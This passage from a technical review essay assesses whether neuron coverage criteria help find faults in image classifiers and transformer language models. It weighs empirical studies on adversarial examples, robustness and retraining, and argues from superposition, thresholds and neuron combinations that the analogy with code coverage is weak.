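Surprise coverage based on likelihood (LSA), the measure of how thinly the training data populate the region around an input's activations, performed best in the study. It had at least a moderate correlation with the share of adversarial inputs on five of the nine networks, including 0.91 to 0.92 on digits and 0.71 to 0.99 on the steering networks. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have many more classes, its correlations were close to zero or negative. Chen and colleagues think this is partly because LSA relies on the class that the network predicts, and these networks are often wrong.

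Even the good results depended on the upper bound, the largest surprise value the score counts. Chen and colleagues first set this bound to the highest value among all their test inputs. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation on digits fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, it fell from between 0.54 and 0.71 to about −0.85.

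The adversarial examples probably filled bins at the top of the range that ordinary inputs never reached, and lowering the bound removed those bins. If so, the successful version of surprise coverage mainly detected extreme inputs. That can still be useful, but a tester who has to choose the upper bound in advance can't count on choosing one that works.

### Does raising coverage lead to more robust networks?

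Several teams studied robustness, a network's ability to give the right answer despite small adversarial changes to its input. In ordinary software, a test helps because a programmer fixes the bug it reveals. The usual counterpart for neural networks is to add the failing inputs to the training data and retrain.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 networks on digits or CIFAR-10 and retrained each one with adversarial examples from three attacks, for 100 networks in total. Their main outcome was the CLEVER score rather than a count of faults. The score estimates the smallest change to an input that changes the network's answer, so a higher score means a more robust network. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the score, between −0.16 and −0.29.

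In their first analysis, Dong and colleagues measured coverage with the same standard test set for every network trained on a given dataset, so differences in coverage came from the networks rather than the tests. A wide network and a deep one can score differently on identical tests for reasons unrelated to testing quality. In their second, more relevant analysis, they found no correlation between how much the adversarial examples increased coverage and how much more robust the network became after retraining, except for a negative correlation for top-k neuron coverage on CIFAR-10.

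Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, measured how robustness changed as coverage increased in eight networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 or photographs of house numbers. For each network, they built a series of training sets, each containing the previous set plus 250 adversarial examples chosen to raise coverage. They retrained the network on each set and attacked it again. Coverage rose throughout, but none of their measures of robustness improved steadily. Across all networks, most correlations between coverage and robustness were weak.

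The experiment also did not control for set size, which grew at each step, but the extra data should have made coverage look more useful. A more serious limitation is that the ten steps added only 2,500 images. For the digit networks, that is about 4 percent of the 60,000 original training images, and random variation in retraining could easily hide the effect of so small an addition.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, replicated this study and added a larger network and a set of satellite images. They again found no steady improvement. For a more direct test, they divided failing inputs into those that raised coverage and those that did not, then retrained networks on one group or the other. If coverage identified more useful tests, the first group should have produced better networks. They found no significant difference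 on 11 measures of quality, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487.

This design comes closer to addressing the right question because every input in both groups was already a failure. However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the groups were equally useful. The published procedure also doesn't make the groups the same size. Once most units are covered, inputs that add nothing to coverage should be far more common, so the second group may have had an advantage from being larger.

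### Coverage-guided fuzzing against gradient attacks

Yan and colleagues also compared DeepHunter, the coverage-guided fuzzer, with PGD. Each tool generated 1,000 images per network, and an image counted as a fault if the network misclassified it. Seven of the eight networks misclassified at least 99.8 percent of PGD's images. DeepHunter's success rate ranged from 61.7 to 94.4 percent. It was higher than PGD's on only one network, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, at 94.4 percent against 88.7.

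DeepHunter also made much larger changes to the pixels, partly because it can rotate and shift images, which changes many pixel values but leaves the content recognizable. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the largest change to a pixel is therefore not an ideal measure of how realistic an image is.

The comparison between DeepHunter and PGD shows that gradients can be used to find adversarial examples efficiently, and Yang and colleagues confirmed this with a second gradient attack. But the two methods differ in more than their use of coverage. Isolating the effect of coverage would require running DeepHunter with the same transformations but without using coverage to choose which images to keep.

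Yan and colleagues also modified a gradient attack to limit how much its images changed coverage. The attack still succeeded almost 100 percent of the time on every network. Adversarial examples are therefore easy to find without exercising new parts of a network, at least as these criteria define them.

DeepHunter and PGD seemed to find different failures. Networks that Yan and colleagues retrained on DeepHunter's images still got almost every PGD image wrong. Retraining with PGD made networks much more resistant to PGD but helped little with DeepHunter's images. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on coverage-driven tests fell after retraining with gradient attacks (p = 0.024).

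One possible reason was that DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, while gradient attacks only adjust pixel values. Yang and colleagues tested this with a version of DeepHunter that could change only brightness, contrast, noise and individual pixels. Retraining with gradient attacks did not repair the failures this version found any better. They concluded that the two methods uncover different defects even when they use the same kind of transformation.

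This is the most interesting argument for coverage-guided testing in these studies, since a tool that finds fewer failures can still be worth running if other tools miss those failures. But the evidence doesn't show that coverage was responsible. Brightening a whole picture is very different from adjusting each pixel slightly in the most damaging direction, even though both only alter pixel values, so a tool that brightened pictures at random might find the same failures.

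The fall in accuracy also has a simpler explanation. Retraining with adversarial examples often makes a network somewhat worse at everything else, and Yang and colleagues found a significant drop on ordinary images too. The figures that Yan and colleagues report for the three house-number networks show how similar the two drops can be:

| Network | Change on ordinary images | Change on DeepHunter's images | Change on PGD images |
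|---|---|---|---|
| First | −3.9 points | −4.8 points | +46.6 points |
| Second | −6.1 points | −4.8 points | +44.6 points |
| Third | −4.9 points | −5.2 points | +50.6 points |

After retraining with PGD, accuracy fell further on DeepHunter's images than on ordinary ones for only two of the eight networks. Retraining clearly did not repair the failures DeepHunter found, but there is little sign that it made the networks worse at handling them in particular.

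### Where coverage has helped

More favorable evidence comes from a fuzzing experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which a fuzzer guided by NLC found far more errors than random mutation did, though partly because it had more attempts per image. This comparison is closer to the control missing for DeepHunter, because both methods mutated images and only one used coverage to select them. But neuron coverage did much worse than NLC in the same experiment.

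Xie and colleagues report that their neuron path coverage, which follows the neurons that contribute most to an answer, responds to both natural errors and adversarial examples. It also has a strong positive correlation with output impartiality. Neuron coverage did poorly on that property when Harel-Canada and colleagues counted strong correlations. Path coverage's correlation with impartiality is partly built in, because the criterion groups paths by predicted class and a suite that produces only one answer can't cover the paths of the other classes. Simply counting the different answers would also reward a suite for producing more of them.

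In each of these results, the criterion uses more information than whether single neurons pass a threshold. The results give some reason to keep looking for better measures, but researchers have not shown that any of these criteria ranks test suites reliably across networks and types of fault.

### What counts as one fault?

Almost all of these studies count wrong answers, many of which may share a cause. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not group wrong answers by the bug that caused them, because doing so would take a lot of manual work.

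Whether a study counts wrong answers or their distinct causes can change the sign of the correlation between coverage and faults found. Suppose one suite of 100 images produces 60 errors, all on road signs that the network misreads in glare. A second suite produces 20 errors with eight different causes, such as glare, snow, graffiti and unusual angles. The second suite probably has higher coverage because its images are more varied. Coverage would therefore look useful if the study counted causes, but misleading if it counted wrong answers.

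In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried to count the causes of errors by clustering similar errors. They used ordinary inputs, four datasets and five networks. The coverage criteria did poorly, even though this comparison is the most favorable to them because it rewards variety. Geometric diversity did much better. It uses a separate, pretrained image network to describe each picture as a list of numbers, then measures the volume that a suite's pictures span. It needs no access to the tested network's activations.

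Their method may favor diversity somewhat, because it groups the errors using features from the same kind of image network as the diversity score. Images with different features will tend both to raise that score and to fall into separate groups. The groups are also only estimates of the underlying causes. Even so, the coverage criteria's poor results are harder to dismiss here than in studies that count every adversarial example as a new fault.

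Researchers can also count faults by seeding them, because they then know what they changed. Kim and colleagues did this with their 101 mutated networks, but they compared only two image sets, which can't establish a correlation. Repeating the experiment with hundreds of test suites of equal size would test coverage much better than another count of adversarial examples, provided that the mutations resemble mistakes developers really make.

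The table compares the main studies on the points that most affect their conclusions.

| Study | What it counted | Inputs | Equal suite sizes? | Relationship with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Robustness scores | Standard test sets, then adversarial examples | Same test set for each dataset in the main comparison | Weak negative for neuron coverage |
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | Wrong answers | Adversarial examples optimized for coverage | Yes, 100 | Inconsistent, near zero on average |
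| Chen and colleagues | Adversarial inputs and wrong answers | Random mixtures, and ordinary inputs alone | Yes, 100 to 1,000 | Mostly weak or negative, better for LSA |
| Yan and colleagues | Robustness after retraining | Adversarial examples chosen for coverage | No | Mostly weak |
| Yang and colleagues | Quality after retraining | Failures that did or did not raise coverage | Not stated | No significant difference |
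| Aghababaeyan and colleagues | Groups of similar errors | Ordinary inputs | Yes | Poor, and weaker than for input diversity |

The type of input matters as much as the way of counting. PGD can turn nearly any picture into a failure, so the number of adversarial examples in a suite mostly depends on how many pictures someone attacked and how strong the attack was, which no coverage criterion should be expected to predict. Failures on ordinary inputs are rarer and depend on which situations the tests include, so a measure of thoroughness ought to help find them. The evidence on these failures is more limited. The random suites of Chen and colleagues differed too little to be a demanding test, so the comparison by Aghababaeyan and colleagues is the strongest evidence that the existing criteria don't help much with natural faults either.

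## Why neurons are not like lines of code

Criteria that count neurons have mostly been poor at predicting which test suites find faults. Better experiments might improve their record, but there are also reasons to doubt the analogy with code coverage itself. It rests on four premises:

1. Each neuron carries out a distinct piece of the network's logic, as a line carries out a piece of a program's.
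2. When a neuron's activation passes the threshold, the network has executed that piece.
3. Faults sit in particular pieces, so a piece that no test has exercised may hide one.
4. A test that exercises a faulty piece has a fair chance of revealing the fault.

For ordinary code, the first two are true almost by definition, because a programmer wrote each line to do something and the line either runs or doesn't. The other two are true often enough to make coverage useful, but for neural networks all four are doubtful.

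### Does each neuron have its own job?

Citing earlier studies of individual neurons, Pei and colleagues argued that neuron coverage is a good measure because each neuron tends to extract a specific feature of the input independently instead of collaborating with others. In a footnote to their car-and-face example, they acknowledged that testers can't always match a neuron to one task.

Some neurons do fit the description. *Zoom In*, an essay on the inner workings of image networks, describes neurons in the InceptionV1 network that each detect curves at a particular angle. As a curve in the picture rotates, one neuron gradually stops responding and the next one starts. The researchers worked out from the weights how these neurons detect curves, then set new weights by hand to do the same, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. If no test activates such a neuron, the tester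 learns that the suite has no clear curves at that angle.

Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* rules out a subtle shared feature, because images generated to activate the neuron show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to unrelated things, so a neuron that responds to dogs' heads facing either left or right doesn't qualify. A single photograph of a cat can cover the cat-and-car neuron, so the coverage report doesn't show whether the test suite includes any cars.

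A network can also spread one concept over many neurons. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. *Zoom In* calls this superposition and suggests that it saves neurons for more important tasks. It works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how this can arise. They treat a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store many more concepts than it has neurons, but the concepts interfere with one another, since the presence of one looks like a faint trace of others.

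In one experiment, they trained a small network to compress five concepts into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. With one corner placed at (1, 0), the directions are:

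| Concept | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

If we treat the two numbers as neurons with a threshold of zero, an input that contains only concept B activates both. Neuron coverage is then 100 percent, although no test has included the other four concepts. An input that contains only concept D activates neither, so it adds nothing to coverage. Elhage and colleagues wouldn't call these numbers neurons, because nothing in the toy network favors these two axes over rotated ones. But superposition could cause the same problem in a layer of real neurons.

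They also say it is very unclear how far their results extend to real networks. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes the observation that neurons respond to unrelated things from superposition, one explanation for it. The observation alone undermines the analogy between neurons and lines of code. The post cites a study of a small language model whose neurons responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. Harel-Canada and colleagues had already used such findings to argue against neuron coverage in 2020, citing a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

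More recent work, however, has found that a small share of a model's neurons can account for a particular behavior. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, chooses the verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". When the researchers held all other neurons at their average activations, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference for "have" over "has" almost perfectly. Any of these neurons may still do something else in another sentence.

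### Is passing a threshold like running a line?

A line of code either runs or doesn't, but a neuron outputs a number, so neuron coverage counts a neuron as exercised only if its output exceeds a threshold. Pei and colleagues justified the threshold by pointing out that a neuron influences later neurons less as its output falls, and not at all when the output is zero. But its influence also depends on the weights of its outgoing connections. A neuron with an output of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 8 adds 0.8 to the next neuron's sum, while one with an output of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 adds 0.45. With the threshold at 0.75, only the second neuron counts as exercised, even though the first contributes more.

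An activation of zero can matter too. Suppose a network checks photographs of building sites and raises a warning unless its "helmet" neuron is active. The warning is the behavior that most needs testing, and it occurs when the neuron is off, but neuron coverage measures only whether some test turns the neuron on.

Activations between zero and the maximum can also carry information. Images that moderately activate InceptionV1's curve detectors tend to show imperfect curves or curves at slightly the wrong angle. A threshold groups these images either with images of perfect curves or with images that contain no curve.

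No natural value for the threshold avoids these problems, and the choice has an enormous effect on the score. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured coverage at four thresholds on the unaltered images for their eight networks:

| Threshold | Average neuron coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% |
| 0.2 | 22.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.2% |

A tester could conclude from the same images that the testing is nearly finished or has barely begun.

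One argument for a high threshold is that a neuron's strongest activations have the clearest meaning. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons in language models with the units of transcoders, networks trained to imitate a layer using units that are rarely active. An automated test measured how easily one unit's examples could be told apart from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder units when the examples came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from their full range. A high threshold would therefore make each covered neuron more meaningful but ignore much of what it does. From informal inspection, Shabalin and Piotrowski believe that weak activations can be just as interpretable as strong ones.

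They also recommend treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. Neurons in the models they studied can output negative numbers. A different input pattern produces a strong negative activation than a strong positive one, and the two have opposite effects on the next step. A rule that counts only activations above a positive threshold misses every negative activation.

Thresholds have one advantage. Kim and colleagues point out that dividing activations into discrete units guarantees that adding tests never lowers the score. This makes thresholds reasonable for bookkeeping, but they don't mark the point at which a neuron starts to matter.

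### Faults that lie between neurons

Even if every neuron had one clear job and a sensible threshold, full neuron coverage could miss a simple fault. Suppose a model has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and should never raise an alarm for any of them. It has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, a − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

The model adds the two activations to get a score and wrongly raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.6.

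| Test (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | no alarm |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no alarm |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | false alarm |

The first two tests activate both neurons, so neuron coverage at a threshold of zero is 100 percent. Neither test reveals the fault, even though they raise each neuron to its highest possible activation. Dividing the activation ranges into sections wouldn't help either, because a tester could cover every section by varying one input while keeping the other at 0, and the score would never exceed 0.5.

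The fault affects every input for which a + b is greater than 1.6, which is 8 percent of the possible inputs. Twenty random tests would have an 81 percent chance of finding it.

The fault is in how the model combines the two neurons, since each one correctly measures how far its input is above 0.5. An engineer could fix the model by raising the alarm level to 1, or by cutting the weight on either neuron from 1 to 0.2. An unexecuted line in a program may contain a mistake that the tests could not have revealed, but here the tests have already exercised every neuron.

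Faults in real networks also don't seem to concentrate in the parts that tests haven't exercised. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* reports that adversarial examples are spread throughout the regions that coverage criteria define. A tester who moves into a new region will therefore probably find some, but could also have found some in the old one.

Covering pairs of neurons would improve the chance of finding the false alarm, because it requires a test with both neurons on. The test (1, 1) does this and reveals the fault, but (0.6, 0.6) also turns both on and has a score of only 0.2. Of all the inputs that turn both on, 32 percent cause a false alarm. A suite with the tests (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) covers every on-off pattern this model can produce and still misses the fault.

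Pair coverage can also miss a fault that occurs only when three neurons are on together. Suppose we add a third input c with its own neuron, h₃ = max(0, c − 0.5), and the false alarm occurs when the score exceeds 1.1. The tests (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) cover every on-off configuration of every pair, but their scores never exceed 1.0. The input (1, 1, 1) turns on all three neurons and triggers the false alarm with a score of 1.5.

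Covering larger combinations of neurons soon becomes impossible. A hundred neurons form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, but they have 2¹⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Pairs are manageable because each test covers one configuration of every pair. If a tester could switch each neuron on and off freely, ten well-chosen tests would cover every configuration of every pair. But each test covers only one pattern of all 100 neurons, so covering every pattern at a billion tests a second would take about 40 trillion years. Even if inputs could produce only a trillionth of those patterns, covering them would take about 40 years.

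Harel-Canada and colleagues use the number of patterns to question whether maximizing neuron coverage is a sensible goal. They imagine a driving network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture with both achieves full coverage, so a tool that only maximizes coverage could stop there without testing a stop sign on an empty road. That single test could miss a fault that appears when only one of the neurons is active, the reverse of the alarm example, where the tests activated the neurons separately and missed the fault in their combination.

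Neurons can also hide one another's faults. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". They switched off nearly all the other neurons of the same type in the six layers involved, then removed members of the group. They measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal with KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities don't change.

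| Neurons removed from the group | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The two most important together | 0.65 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting. If one of the six neurons stopped working, a test could exercise the group and still pass because the other five would compensate. But in another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A coverage score would count the neurons in both groups the same way.

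### What defenders of the analogy can reply

On one view, critics expect neuron coverage to guarantee that tests find faults, which code coverage never could. The cinema program from the first section could pass tests that ran every line and still charge a 12-year-old the wrong price. Programs also have faults that depend on combinations of branches, and a program with 100 independent branches has as many possible paths as 100 neurons have on-off patterns.

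A test suite with full line coverage can still miss a fault, so the same limitation is not enough reason to reject neuron coverage. But programmers usually write code so that most lines interact directly with only a few others, and they can often test one function at a time. In a fully connected layer, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, so faults that depend on combinations of neurons are probably a much larger share of the problem.

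The defenders' best argument concerns neurons that never activate. Suppose the alarm model's test suite contains only (0, 0) and (1, 0). The second neuron outputs zero on both tests, so the suite would pass whether its outgoing weight was 1 or 1,000, even though a weight of 1,000 would give the input (0, 1) a score of 500. The analogy holds here for neurons that output exactly zero when inactive, because tests that never activate such a neuron can't reveal a mistake in how the network uses it when it is on.

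The argument works only with the threshold at zero, where most neurons are easy to cover. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured 95 percent coverage at that threshold in one photograph classifier with 532,490 neurons, before they altered any images. About 26,000 neurons were still uncovered, but a list of them is much harder to use than a list of unexecuted lines. A tester can usually see from the code how to reach a line, but would first have to find out what activates each neuron, and some neurons may not activate on any realistic input.

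The third reply is that researchers have been counting the wrong units. If one neuron can have several meanings, or several neurons can perform one function together, testers could instead count groups of neurons or the concepts that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the activations. Shilov and colleagues found thousands of candidate groups by looking for neurons that repeatedly mattered together across ten million prompts. They tested each group on new prompts by removing it, and separately by keeping it while removing most other neurons in the same layers.

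At least one group accounted for what one or more layers contributed to the prediction in 10.3 percent of the new prompts, compared with 3 percent for a random baseline. This is good evidence that some groups are real working parts of the model. However, a coverage criterion based on these groups would have nothing to count in about nine out of ten prompts, though better methods may find more groups.

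Learned units, such as those in a transcoder, may help where a concept has no neuron of its own. When the language model Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer activate. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder units that responded specifically to red. They are unsure how far such units reflect concepts that the original model represents, so a test suite could cover every transcoder unit without exercising all the parts that the model uses.

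Better units would address the first premise and perhaps the second, but they wouldn't remove the problem of combinations. The two neurons in the alarm example already have one clear meaning each, and full coverage of them still misses the fault. Meaningful units would mainly help by letting a tester choose which combinations to cover. Nobody can test every pattern of 100 neurons, but someone testing a driving system could require at least one test in which "stop sign" and "heavy snow" appear together.

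## Neuron coverage in language models

Most of the evidence on coverage comes from networks that classify images. Language models take text of varying length, and many also generate text. Testers measuring their coverage must therefore decide which internal values count as neurons and where in the text to read them.

### How a transformer processes text

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer changes the list, and the list at a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. The standard version of BERT, a Google model from 2018, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each.

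Each layer updates the hidden states in two steps. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. The model computes three lists for every token, called its query, key and value. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d) over all tokens m that i can see

Here d is the length of a key. If a token can attend to two tokens and the scores inside the exponentials are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the token receives 88 percent of the first token's value and 12 percent of the second's. In "The nurse lost her keys", this could carry information from "nurse" to "her". Several attention heads do this in parallel with different weights. The layer then joins their results and multiplies them by a learned weight matrix.

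The second step is a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. It expands the token's list of numbers into a longer one, applies a simple fixed function to every number, and shortens the result back to the original length. The model adds the output of each step to the hidden state instead of replacing it.

### Which outputs count as neurons

Ren and colleagues count four sets of activations in each layer as neurons: the concatenated outputs of the attention heads, the final output of the attention step, the hidden activations of the feed-forward network, and that network's final output. They exclude queries, keys and values, which they treat as intermediate steps. In BERT, this gives 768 + 768 + 3,072 + 768 = 5,376 neurons per layer, or 64,512 across its 12 layers.

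Only the 3,072 values in the middle of the feed-forward layer resemble the neurons of an image network. The others are plain weighted sums, and zero has no special meaning for them, so a threshold is even harder to justify for them.

In *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022) instead counted both attention weights and hidden states in BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, and treated every position in the text as separate. For texts of up to 128 tokens, this gives BERT about 1.3 million hidden-state units and 2.4 million attention units, even before each unit's range is divided into sections. To reduce the number, they trained a filter that ignores words and word pairs with little effect on the model's answer. Sekhon and colleagues also tried traditional coverage on transformers before Ren and colleagues, who believed they were the first.

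### One neuron, many tokens

In a text of 20 tokens, each neuron has 20 activations. Ren and colleagues average them into one value, much as DeepXplore averages a feature map over the positions in an image. This gives every text the same number of values, whatever its length, and reduces the computation needed to measure coverage.

However, averaging can hide a brief, strong response. Suppose a neuron outputs 8 on the word "poison" and 0 on every other token. In a 10-token sentence that contains "poison" once, its average is 0.8, which passes a threshold of 0.5. In a 20-token sentence that contains the word once, its average is 0.4, so the neuron counts as inactive. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons that activate only at the first few positions in a text. If such a neuron outputs 2 on the first three of 128 tokens, its average is less than 0.05.

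Positive and negative activations can also cancel out when averaged over tokens. A neuron that outputs 3 on one token and −3 on another has the same average as one that outputs 0 on both. Averages also don't show whether two neurons responded to the same token or to different ones, which matters if a fault depends on their combination.

Two other teams avoided averaging. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) read each neuron once, at the last token of the prompt. In the models they studied, a neuron's value at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's values can reflect the whole prompt. In *LeCov*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2024; a different Xie from the one behind neuron path coverage) count a neuron as covered if it passes the threshold on any token the model generates.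 This catches brief activations but makes the criterion easy to satisfy. For example, a neuron with an independent 1 percent chance of passing on each token has an 87 percent chance of passing at least once in a 200-token answer.

### Do errors add more coverage than harmless changes?

Ren and colleagues tested six models: three encoders, which read text (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), two decoders, which generate text one token at a time (GPT-2 and LLaMA), and T5, which combines an encoder and a decoder. The tasks were translation, summarization and four kinds of classification (news topic, sentiment, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether one sentence follows from another). The seven criteria were neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, causality-aware coverage and two versions of NLC.

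For classification, they started with 5,000 inputs that the model classified correctly and made two altered versions of each. One had a small random change to its characters or words that left the model's answer correct. The other had a change, found by an attack, that made the answer wrong. In one question, for example, changing "How" to "Htow" did not affect the model's correct answer, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made it wrong. Adding either set to the original inputs doubles the size of the suite, so the comparison controls for suite size, which *DeepGauge* did not do.

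The table shows coverage before and after adding the erroneous inputs. The ranges cover three attacks.

| Criterion | BERT, before | BERT, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.967–0.968 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.606–0.616 |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.830 | 0.852–0.864 | 0.371 | 0.401–0.417 |
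| 100-section coverage | 0.930 | 0.954–0.960 | 0.875 | 0.906–0.921 |
| Boundary coverage | 0.496 | 0.657–0.704 | 0.450 | 0.616–0.675 |

At the two lower thresholds, BERT's neuron coverage is full or almost full before any erroneous inputs are added, so adding them can barely raise it. Boundary coverage has much more room to rise, but its starting values are surprisingly high. Ordinary test inputs should rarely push neurons outside their training range, and in *DeepGauge* they covered only 4 to 9 percent of the boundary units. The ranges in the language study may have come from too small a sample of the training data.

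Harmless changes produced nearly the same gains as errors:

| Criterion | Encoders: harmless / errors | Decoders: harmless / errors | T5: harmless / errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 0.024 / 0.026 | 0.019 / 0.041 | 0.028 / 0.030 |
| 100-section coverage | 0.028 / 0.029 | 0.038 / 0.042 | 0.042 / 0.044 |
| Boundary coverage | 0.193 / 0.198 | 0.216 / 0.221 | 0.208 / 0.199 |
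| Strong activation coverage | 0.194 / 0.201 | 0.218 / 0.226 | 0.206 / 0.209 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.007 / 0.010 | 0.001 / 0.006 | 0.005 / 0.006 |

Boundary coverage, for instance, rose by 19.8 percentage points when the encoders received inputs they got wrong, and by 19.3 when they received altered inputs they got right. A tester could not tell from a rise of this size whether the encoders had handled the inputs correctly.

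The paper gives two figures, 0.32 and 0.28 percent, for how much more errors raise coverage than harmless changes do, on average across 11 criterion settings and three kinds of model. The 0.28 is the difference between two totals, 2.849 and 2.757, divided by these 33 cases, so it is in percentage points. But the gains printed in the paper's table add up to 1.596 and 1.520, which gives an average difference of 0.23 points. The 0.32 doesn't follow from either pair of totals. The discrepancy matters little in practice because all three figures are tiny.

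The difference was larger than average in decoders. At a threshold of 0.75, errors raised their neuron coverage by more than twice as much as harmless changes did, and decoders account for about 70 percent of the total difference between errors and harmless changes. Most chatbots are decoders, so it is worth checking whether this result can be replicated. Ren and colleagues repeated each comparison on five subsamples, and errors raised coverage by significantly more than harmless changes in 16 of the 33 cases, so there seems to be a weak signal. However, it may not come from the errors themselves, because an attack searches for a change that defeats the model and may alter the text more than random noise does.

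The two versions of NLC did worst. The original score is a variance, so it can fall when tests are added, and it did with all three attacks on BERT, Llama-2 and T5. The other version, which counts only increases, rose in some cases and fell in others. Ren and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on the order of the tests.

### Coverage as a measure of variety

Coverage did better at recognizing varied test suites. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 real texts with 5,000 slightly altered copies of a small subset, and with a larger set of such copies. They expected the real texts to score highest and the smaller set of copies lowest. By their count, this happened in 26 of 33 classification configurations. One of the 26 shouldn't count, because the printed scores for T5 under the second version of NLC are 0.479 for the real texts and 0.481 for the larger set of copies. The paper's overall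 figure of 44 out of 56, which includes translation and summarization, should also be out of 55.

Comparing the two sets of 5,000 is a cleaner test because they are the same size. The real texts scored higher in 30 of the 33 configurations. The other three were ties under neuron coverage at low thresholds, where the scores were at or near their maximum.

Yuan and colleagues found the opposite for several criteria on images, where noisy copies of a few pictures added more coverage than real pictures did. They counted only coverage that the training data had not already reached, which may explain part of the difference. Averaging over tokens may explain some of the rest, because changing a word or two often barely changes the average for a whole text.

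In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 inputs from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split evenly between two classes. Coverage increased in that order in 30 of 33 configurations, though one of the 30 depends on reading a printed 0.11 as 0.011. The most informative comparison is again between the two larger suites, which are equal in size. The mixed suite had higher coverage in 31 configurations. On BERT, for example, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 was 0.675 for the one-class suite and 0.830 for the mixed suite.

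These results are encouraging, but the differences in variety they test are easy to detect without coverage. If the inputs are labeled, counting the labels shows whether the classes are balanced, and ordinary text comparison would find most near-copies. Coverage would be more valuable if it could distinguish between two test suites that look equally varied to a person.

Coverage may still be useful for trimming repetitive test suites. Sekhon and colleagues applied their criterion to tests from CheckList, a tool that generates sentences from templates and transformations, and discarded each test that added no coverage. The suites shrank by 64 percent on average, while the failure rate among the remaining tests rose by an average of 13 percentage points. Template-based tests have a lot of repetition to remove because they contain many sentences such as "I liked the cabin crew" and "I liked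 this aircraft".

### Coverage-guided generation

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a fuzzer. It started from 1,000 texts and produced 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. A new text counted as a failure if it changed the model's answer.

| Guidance | Failures out of 10,000 | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 | – |
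| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 seconds |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 seconds |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 seconds |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 seconds |

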